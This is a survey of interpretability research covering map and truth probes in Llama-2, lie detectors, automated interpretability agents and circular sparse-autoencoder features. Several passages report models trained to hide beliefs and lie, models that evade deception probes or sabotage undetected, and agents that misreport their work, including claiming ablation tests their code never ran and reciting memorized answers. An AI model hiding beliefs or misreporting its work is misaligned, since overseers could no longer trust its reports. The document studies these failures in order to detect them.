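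A model contains a map if a simple probe can read roughly correct positions from its activations, including for places the probe was not trained on. To have a world model in the stronger sense, it must also use those positions to work out other things, such as how far apart two cities are. Gurnee and Tegmark give good evidence of a map, at least at the scale of the world and the United States, but they only conjecture that the model uses it this way.

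Marcus describes a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The paper's world map puts a number of North American cities in the Atlantic. If Llama-2 calculated distances from this map, its answers for those cities should be wrong in a matching way, and Davis would bet heavily that they are not. But correct answers would not rule out an internal map, because the mistake may lie in the probe's conversion to degrees. Davis also complains that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict longitude in that form, so the map would look like this however the model stores longitude.

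A better test would move a city's stored position and check whether its distances to several other cities change consistently. The experiments on birth years fall short because they change only the number that the prompt asks for. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) comes a little closer. In prompts such as "In 1950, there", replacing the model's representation of the year with that of another year shifts the tense of the verb it predicts. The model therefore uses the year to choose the tense, not just to report the year.

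For space, the nearest equivalent involves small scenes described in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), changing an object's position in the model's internal representation changed the direction the model gave for that object as intended in 74.3 percent of cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports that changing spatial activations changes a model's answers, but it finds that different spatial tasks rely on largely separate features rather than a single map, and that these features are only weakly linked to the model's decisions.

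## 2023: Finding a direction for truth in Llama-2

The map and date probes found properties of single places and people in Llama-2. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks (then at Northeastern University) and Tegmark (2023) looked in the same models for a direction that represents whether a whole statement is true. Such a direction could help people detect when a model writes something it represents as false. Other groups had already trained probes for this purpose, but *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that two of their methods failed in very basic ways. One, for example, broke down on statements containing the word "not".

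### Simple statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models could almost certainly classify correctly as true or false. One set placed cities in countries, as in "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Others gave the meanings of Spanish words or compared numbers between 51 and 99. Most sets had a counterpart that reversed each statement by adding "not" or changing "larger" to "smaller". Two more sets joined statements about cities with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half was true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 percent, so the whole sentence was true half the time. Marks and Tegmark used three messier collections from earlier research only for testing.

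The datasets include negated statements because true sentences also tend to be probable. Truth and the log-probability that Llama-2-70B gave a sentence had a correlation of 0.85 for the plain statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words, so a probe trained on these sets could succeed by detecting probable text. Adding "not" reverses the relation, with correlations of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

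As a second control, the researchers collected 10,000 passages that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. A probe trained on these passages can learn to detect how probable text is, but not whether it is true.

### Locating the information

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where a model might store the truth of a statement. They gave Llama-2-13B two statements labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied the activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. A copied activation matters if it makes TRUE more likely relative to FALSE.

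Three groups of activations mattered. One was at the city's name and probably represented the city. Another already encoded the answer "true" or "false". The third was at the statement's last word and full stop, where the model has read the whole statement but not yet been asked about it. The researchers used this third group for the rest of the study, taking the activation at the full stop in layer 15 for the 13B model. The largest model was less consistent, summarising statements about cities at the full stop but not statements about Spanish words.

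They then plotted the activations along their first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, which can be found without labeling the statements as true or false. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements formed separate groups in each of the simple sets.

The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 7B model, number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each split into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, the two directions aligned. Across the layers of the 13B model, the true-false directions for plain and negated statements about cities were first opposite, then at right angles, and finally the same. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models and early layers represent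 something like whether words go together, and that larger models and later layers also represent truth.

### The difference of means and logistic regression

An invented model whose activations each consist of two numbers shows how such a feature can mislead a probe. A true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation, and a false one subtracts it. Words that go together, like "Paris" and "France", add (0.5, 1), and words that don't go together subtract it.

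| Statement | True? | Words go together? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | (1.5, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | (−1.5, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | (0.5, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | (−0.5, 1) |

The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

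θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

P(true) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activation minus the overall average, and σ turns the score into a probability. A positive score counts as true. Trained on the first two statements alone, the probe gets θ = (3, 2). It gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −0.5 and wrongly classifies it as false. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction and makes the same mistake, because no method can separate two properties that always occur together in its training data.

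With all four statements, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which is the direction for truth. Logistic regression now gives a different direction, (1, −0.5), because it tends towards the boundary with the widest gap when a line can separate the classes perfectly. Along this direction, every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1, because the −0.5 cancels the effect of word association. It classifies all four statements correctly, but it isn't the direction along which this model stores truth.

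The difference matters for interventions. Adding θ to "Paris is not in France" gives (1.5, 1), which changes only the truth of the statement. The equivalent shift along the regression direction, (1.6, −0.8), gives (1.1, 0.2), which also reduces the strength of the word association from 1 to 0.2.

To classify new examples of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark adjust the probe to σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance within each class. They prove that for Gaussian data with the same covariance in both classes, Σ⁻¹θ is the logistic regression direction. Researchers can therefore use θ to intervene and Σ⁻¹θ to classify.

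### Transfer and interventions

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95 percent of the plain Spanish statements correctly with every training method the researchers used. The two sets differ in topic and sentence pattern, so the probes must have found something fairly general. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped mostly with negated Spanish statements. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on sets where truth and probability agree, but worse than chance on some sets where they conflict. This is good evidence that the truth probes detect more than probability.

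To test whether the models use the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model for a label. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

effect = (D(false, shifted) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. A shift that raises D for false statements to 0.5 has an effect of 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones.

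| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
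| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means did far better than logistic regression in the 13B model, but its advantage in the 70B model was small and inconsistent. The last row is a problem for the paper's interpretation because a direction learned from probable and improbable text still changed many of the model's labels, even though it can't reliably classify statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because truth and probability nearly coincide for the Spanish statements. If so, this test can't show whether the other directions changed the model's representation of a statement's truth or of its plausibility. Repeating the test on negated statements would have been more informative.

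### A second dimension for negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failures on negated statements with two directions instead of one. Their account amounts to

activation ≈ average + t g + t p q

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general, while q represents truth with its sign reversed by negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of g and q, and the q part gives the wrong answer once a statement contains "not". The invented example has this form, with g = (1, 0) and q = (0.5, 1). According to the researchers' summary of *Truth is Universal*, a classifier based on this finding reached 94 percent accuracy on simple statements and 95 percent on more complex lies.

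The second dimension may be only a stage in the model's processing. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on negated ones, which means they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. At layer 7, q explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and g about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers g explained more than q. This supports Marks and Tegmark's observation that the directions rotate into alignment as the model processes a statement.

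Poulis and colleagues also found limits that negation doesn't explain. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one.

### Truth and common belief

Marks and Tegmark conceded that they can't use their simple statements to distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", an objection they credit to Levinstein and Herrmann. For example, the statement that Paris is in France is both true and commonly believed. Their messier test data don't resolve the problem, because people supplied some of the labels. These people labelled as true the statement that tomatoes are not a vegetable, which depends on whether one uses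 the botanical or the culinary definition.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed one way a model trained to predict text could come to represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network first memorized the facts and much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. Andreas's network had inferred the type of author in an invented encyclopedia for a similar reason. This mechanism makes a truth direction plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection. A misconception that reliable writers share will appear among their true statements, so the same training should place it on the true side.

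### From true statements to honest models

A statement's truth is separate from a model's honesty in asserting it. Marks and Tegmark excluded deception from their definition of truth, along with cases where a model gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. A probe can also disagree with a model's output when the model isn't lying. Kevin Liu, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Andreas documented three kinds of disagreement in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), and Poulis and colleagues summarize that the probes were often just better calibrated where the output was uncertain.

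Later researchers tested how well truth probes transfer to a model's own statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including facts, logic and events in fiction. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the data did well in every case, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind of statement doesn't find it.

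Intervening along a general truth direction in a smaller Llama model slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while most domain-specific directions slightly strengthened it. Marks and Tegmark's interventions had changed how a model labels a statement in its prompt. The newer result suggests that a direction that affects those labels doesn't necessarily control what the model itself asserts.

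*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) recreated a Marks-style truth probe and tested it on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. When the true and false answers both followed the character's instructions, the probe's AUROC was 0.607. Training the probe on the same statements in a chat format raised this to 0.885, so the format caused much of the failure. Both versions did very well when the researchers made false answers more probable than true ones, which supports Marks and Tegmark's claim that the direction doesn't just track probability.

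Both probes failed badly when the true answer broke an instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, a model asked to give 7 + 6 in square brackets might answer "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]". The probes scored 0.07 and 0.105 on such pairs, so they nearly always ranked the false answer as truer. Von Klinski and colleagues then added training examples in which following the instructions meant giving a false answer. The new probe scored 0.976 on the role-play test, which suggests that better training data can fix at least this failure.

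Lies that come from a model's training are harder to detect than lies that come from its instructions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they held the belief they denied. A standard linear deception probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that read the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other checks. The researchers suggest combining several layers, as do the probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports success in detecting sabotage and deception that models don't put into words.

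Marks later helped build Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing something it does know, so a lie and an honest answer can have the same words. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, took the difference of means between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. But when Al Zami and colleagues set the cutoffs to flag only 1 percent of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

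## 2023–2026: Automated agents that experiment on other models

To find directions for truth or birth year in Llama-2, researchers had to choose the property, collect labelled examples and design the interventions themselves. Nobody could do this by hand for every unit of a large network. Torralba's vision researchers, working with Andreas's group, have tried to automate the work. They began with only the labelling of single neurons, and since 2023 they have tried to automate the experiments too.

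### Labels from examples

For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Torralba and colleagues used images in which people had outlined objects, materials and other concepts. They marked the regions where a neuron was most active and scored each concept by

overlap = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true)

with the areas added up over all the images. The concept with the highest score became the neuron's label.

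Suppose a neuron is active on 100 squares of a grid. Dogs cover 80 squares, 40 of them active, and cars cover 60 others, 45 of them active. Each concept's score is the number of active squares it covers, divided by the number of squares that are active, covered by the concept, or both. "Dog" scores 40/140, or 0.29, and "car" scores 45/115, or 0.39. The label would be "car", although the neuron is active on almost as many dog squares. In 2020, Mu and Andreas therefore searched for logical combinations of concepts using AND, OR and NOT. In this example, "dog OR car" scores 85/155, or 0.55.

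Both methods can use only concepts that somebody has outlined in the images. MILAN, which Hernandez and others from the two groups published in 2022, writes free descriptions instead. It learned from people's descriptions of the image regions that excite neurons, and it looks for the description d with the highest value of

log P(d | regions) − log P(d)

This measures the mutual information between the description and the regions. The second term penalises descriptions that would suit almost any neuron. If "an animal" has a probability of 0.2 given the regions and 0.1 in general, it is twice as likely as usual. If "a dog's ear" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, it is 50 times as likely, so MILAN ranks it higher.

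All three methods work from a fixed set of images, so they can't separate things that always appear together. If every image that excites a neuron shows a man in a suit, the neuron could be responding to the tie, the collar or the chin. MIT CSAIL's 2024 project page *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* therefore describes such labels as hypotheses rather than causal explanations. An agent can test them by choosing new inputs, observing the response and using the result to choose the next inputs.

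### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of most real neurons, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions whose behaviour they knew exactly. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept, or a part of a network that stores facts, such as the capital of each country. To make the functions harder to describe, the team combined them, added noise, or changed what they do for some inputs, as in a function that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

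The agent can run the function on inputs of its choice and read the outputs, but it can't see the code. In one run, GPT-4 investigated a function that responds to road transport. GPT-4 first tested unrelated words and got 0.98 for "car" but less than 0.01 for "dog" and "house". It then tried other vehicles and got 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train" and almost zero for "boat". After testing a few more, it concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

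For numeric functions, the agent also writes code that imitates the function f. If g is the agent's version, it passes when

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1

for x from −128 to 128. For functions on letters, the code has to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. To score descriptions in words, a separate language model reads the description and picks which of three examples it fits, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives GPT-4's success rates, in percent.

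| Function | What the score measures | Agent alone | Fixed examples, no experiments | Agent starting from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33 | – | – |
| Letters | Code | 23 | – | – |
| Letters | Description | 82 | – | – |
| Concepts | Description | 56 | 89 | 89 |
| Facts | Description | 78 | 74 | 92 |

For concepts, the agent did much worse than the same model working from fixed examples. The comparison was uneven because two of the ten fixed examples always came from a list people had written for that function. An agent that begins with words like "apple" and "dog" may never find a concept as narrow as arachnids. For facts, experiments helped, and combining them with the examples gave the best results.

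Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agents tended to capture a function's general behaviour and miss local exceptions. An agent that tests Japan, France and Kenya will conclude that a function returns capitals, and it has no particular reason to try Peru, where the function might return something else. In a real network, such an exception could be a group of people for whom the model works badly.

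The scoring can also miss local errors. One numeric function stays at about 9.7, drops steeply around x = 6 and then stays at about 0.7. GPT-4 sampled every whole number from −50 to 50, including 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6, but reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. Its code is badly wrong across a dozen inputs and nearly perfect everywhere else. By the formula above, its error is only about 0.04, which counts as a success.

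### An agent that edits images

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave an agent called MAIA access to real image networks. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, and writes short programs that combine several tools. One tool finds the 15 images in a large collection that activate a neuron most strongly. Others generate an image from a description, edit an existing image, or use a separate copy of GPT-4V, which isn't given MAIA's current hypothesis, to describe the results.

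MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one of MAIA's investigations. The images that most excited a neuron showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response, which supports the necktie hypothesis. MAIA can also put the bow tie on a pet instead of a child, to check whether the neuron responds only when a person is in the picture. It then revises its hypotheses and continues until it settles on a label.

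The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of these neurons using the same tools. To score a label, the team had GPT-4 pick descriptions of images that should excite the neuron if the label were right, made the images with an image generator, and measured the neuron's response. In the classifier ResNet-152, the average response was 2.99 for MILAN's labels, 3.50 for MAIA's and 4.15 for the experts'. In CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, the figures were 2.79, 3.41 and 3.29.

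Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA's labels as often on par with those of experts, but their own test with members of the public supports a more modest claim. Participants read a label and chose which of four sets of images excited the neuron, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Network | MILAN's labels | MAIA's labels | Experts' labels |
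|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP | 57.2 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| DINO | 48.0 | 67.4 | 81.2 |

MAIA did better on artificial neurons, which the team built from an object detector so that the correct label for each was known. Judges preferred its labels to MILAN's in 73 percent of comparisons and to the experts' in 53 percent. But these neurons respond only to fairly simple concepts, such as stripes or a dog on a leash, while real neurons can respond to patterns that are harder to name.

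### Removing misleading features

MAIA's labels can also help repair a network, which is the kind of use Casper and Hadfield-Menell had asked for. In one experiment, the team trained a small network to recognize four breeds of dog from images in which each breed usually appeared against the same kind of background. On test images with different backgrounds, the network's accuracy was 73.1 percent.

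The team gave MAIA the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and asked which responded to a single breed regardless of background. MAIA chose 22. A new classifier that was also trained on the misleading images, but used only these neurons, reached 83.7 percent accuracy. Choosing 22 neurons with a standard statistical method gave 75.7 percent, and choosing them at random gave 70.5 percent. The statistical method reached 86.5 percent when it had a small set of images that mixed breeds and backgrounds evenly, so MAIA is most useful when no such images are available.

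MAIA's experiments seem to have helped. When GPT-4V only described the images that most activated each neuron, and the researchers kept the neurons whose descriptions mentioned dogs, accuracy was 69.0 percent. The comparison isn't perfect, because only MAIA was explicitly told to look for misleading backgrounds.

The team also used MAIA to look for biases in ResNet-152's answers. MAIA found, for example, that the network tended to misclassify black Labradors, which suggests a bias towards yellow ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this experiment exploratory and say it finds only broad categories of failure.

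MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the real images had, and it gave the neuron a label specific to that scene without testing anything else. The researchers call this confirmation bias. Their instruction to update hypotheses only when an experiment produced higher activations than before may have contributed, because evidence against a hypothesis often comes from lower activations.

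### Checking the conclusion before stopping

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this weakness with SAIA, an agent that has to test its conclusion on new images before it can stop. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes a test on a network that recognizes teddy bears. SAIA first concluded that the network gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. Another language model then described ten images that should score high if this were true and ten that should score low, and an image generator drew them. The scores didn't separate as predicted. The highest-scoring images showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis to interaction with a child and began a new round of experiments.

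To test SAIA, the team built 130 object detectors that each depend on something they should ignore, much as Casper and colleagues had planted flaws in a classifier. Each detector combines two existing networks. For example, if one network detects birds and the other detects beaches, the combined detector gives a bird a lower score when there is no beach. The 18 kinds of dependence include colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture.

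The main measure was how well SAIA's description predicted which images would score high and which low. SAIA's predictions improved over the rounds and ended well ahead of those from a version of MAIA with the same tools and language model. Some improvement is unsurprising, because SAIA's own check measures almost the same thing. But SAIA still did better when the team ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept whichever description scored best on this measure.

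SAIA's advantage is clearer in a small test on detectors that depend on two attributes, where the team compared each agent's conclusion with the true answer. When a detector required both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five cases and MAIA in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five cases and MAIA in none. SAIA probably stopped once it had an explanation that worked, so the extra check doesn't fully prevent early stopping.

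SAIA also found dependencies in widely used networks. It reported that YOLOv8, which the team tested as a detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 with crosswalks and 0.07 without them, so the dependence isn't limited to artificial images. The evidence for some of the findings about CLIP is weaker. For wine glasses, average scores with and without the attribute differed by 0.06 on generated images but only 0.01 on real ones.

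### Image generators and cost

SAIA tests its ideas with generated images, so biases in the image generator can affect its experiments. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always produced a man. If a tie detector also responds more strongly to men, SAIA rarely gets the images of women it needs for comparison. Li and colleagues varied the generator's share of men and women, and SAIA found the detector's bias every time, but it needed more rounds when the images skewed towards men. In another test, half of the calls to the generator returned unrelated images, and SAIA detected the problem in 80 percent of the affected trials. It did worse on detectors with unusual biases, such as one that responds more to aprons on men. The researchers attribute this partly to assumptions built into the language model.

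Ten rounds of SAIA cost about three dollars, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. At three rounds each, describing 10,000 features would cost about 9,000 dollars and take seven to fourteen months on a single graphics card like the one the team used. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of naming too expensive for the full dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. They first select the few dozen features that a task needs, few enough for an agent to name and a person to check. Training models to describe their own workings, which a later section covers, could avoid the need to investigate each feature separately.

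### Agents that explain language models

Researchers have started to use similar agents on language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinates others that extract features with a sparse autoencoder and then explain them. A team that included Torralba, Andreas and Rott Shaham instead studied circuits, the groups of attention heads and MLPs that together perform a task.

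In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that other researchers had already explained. The agent had to work out each part's function by patching activations, examining which words each head attends to, and reading the words that the intermediate activations favour. GPT-5 then judged which of the published explanations the agent's answer matched.

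The agent's answers often agreed with the published ones. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part, but the same model's answers also often agreed when it received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. Experiments had helped MAIA choose better neurons, but here the fixed results already included patching, so new experiments probably had less to add. A better investigation that led to the same answer also didn't raise the score.

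Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. On 150 ordinary texts, Haklay and colleagues found that the previous word received the most attention only 42 percent of the time, so an agent would have lost points for correctly rejecting the old label.

A more serious problem is that the agent may have already memorized the answers. One of the six tasks was the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, which Casper had criticized. When asked about it without running any experiments, Claude listed the individual heads and their published functions. The memorization was easy to miss because Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task during the investigation, and its answers there were imperfect. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized this circuit. For a less familiar task, Claude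 could guess a mechanism close to the published one.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × (real result) + α × (shuffled result)

Noise substantially lowered the agent's performance when α was above 0.7, which suggests the agent was using the evidence and not only reciting from memory. Below 0.7, performance hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was filling the gaps from memory. Newer models may design better experiments, but their training data probably also contain more of the published answers.

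Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change therefore gives a distance between any two heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The quality of the grouping is the average of

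(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. For the Mary and John circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's 0.03 on average, and random ones −0.28. For a circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box, the experts' groups scored 0.17 and the agent's −0.13. The agent did better than chance in both cases but much worse than the experts, a gap partly hidden in the comparison with published explanations. The test measures only how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

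Other researchers check the agent's work as well as its conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an evaluator that reruns an agent's code. In one replication of a GPT-2 circuit, the agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 in all three runs. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same evaluator, gives a worse example: agents claimed to have tested a model by removing parts of it, but their code showed that they hadn't. The speaker argues that automated research will need automated evaluation, but that researchers don't yet have the tools to check the evaluators.

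## 2024–2026: Circular features and tests of sparse autoencoders

An agent that names the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary relies on those entries being the right things to name. Each entry is a single direction, and a feature can only be more or less present along it. This suits a property such as "the text is French" better than it suits the days of the week, because Monday follows Sunday, but the last point on a straight line can't be next to the first.

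In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues from Tegmark's group looked for features that need more than one dimension. They dispute only the claim that every feature is a single direction. They first called the paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", but the longer title is more accurate because a circular feature lies in a plane and a linear probe can read its two coordinates.

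### Features that don't split

Two unrelated features also fill a plane if one plots them together, so the team needed a definition that excludes such cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The paper's example is latitude and longitude.
- The parts are never active together, as when a model has a separate direction for each breed of dog.

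Suppose a model placed the four seasons at the corners of a square. If you rotate the square so its sides line up with the axes, each season becomes a combination of two independent yes-or-no values. The square is therefore reducible, even though its corners lie on a circle. The seven days of the week on a circle don't split this way, because if their coordinates were independent, the days would form a full rectangular grid, and no such grid with more than four points fits on a circle.

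Real activations are too noisy for a strict test, so the team scored each candidate plane on both conditions. One score is the lowest mutual information between the plane's two coordinates under any rotation, which is near zero if some rotation makes them independent. The other is the largest share of points close to any single line, which is high if only one part is active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder can help find circles even though each of its entries is a single direction. Two entries could describe a whole circle, but both would have to be active almost all the time, which the training penalty discourages. The autoencoder instead tends to learn many entries spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring entries point in similar directions, so the team grouped entries by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

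In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by eye. Three groups formed circles, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. In Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, they also found circles for weekdays and months, with "winter" between December and January, but no other clear case among roughly 2,000 groups. This is good evidence that such features exist but not that they are common. They don't know whether there are few such features, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them.

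### Two days after Saturday

With Monday at 0 degrees and 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees between days, Saturday is at 257.1 degrees. Two days are a turn of 102.9 degrees. The angles add up to 360, which is Monday. In coordinates, Saturday is (−0.22, −0.97) and the two-day turn is (−0.22, 0.97), and the Clock's formulas from modular addition give

first coordinate = (−0.22)(−0.22) − (−0.97)(0.97) ≈ 1

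second coordinate = (−0.97)(−0.22) + (−0.22)(0.97) = 0

When Engels and colleagues asked about the point (1, 0), Mistral 7B correctly answered Monday, but Llama 3 8B answered Tuesday. Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right and Llama got 29. On the 144 month questions, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as by guessing, so it has the circular features but doesn't use them for this task.

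The researchers tested whether Mistral and Llama use the circle. They fitted a circle to the activations at the starting day, moved the point to another day's position, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded after the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt. When the researchers tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

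The autoencoder's circle also worked, although its plane was found without weekday labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point on this circle raised the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the questions themselves. At layer 6, the fitted plane had no such effect, but the autoencoder's plane gave 2.32.

The activations at the end of the prompt showed no obvious circle for the answer until the team subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately. Either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm could produce this circle. In the published lists of mistakes, 30 of Mistral's 37 wrong answers are exactly one day or month too early. A rotation that falls slightly short would cause this, but so would counting the starting day as the first. Llama's weekday mistakes look different, since 18 of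 its 20 wrong answers were Tuesday or Thursday.

Tegmark's group later found that models represent ordinary numbers on a helix, which also needs several dimensions. If a model computes with a whole plane, studying the dozens of dictionary entries for arcs in that plane one by one is a poor way to understand the computation.

### Parallelograms, lobes and the shape of the whole dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied how the entries in a dictionary are arranged relative to each other. They looked for patterns at three scales, using autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

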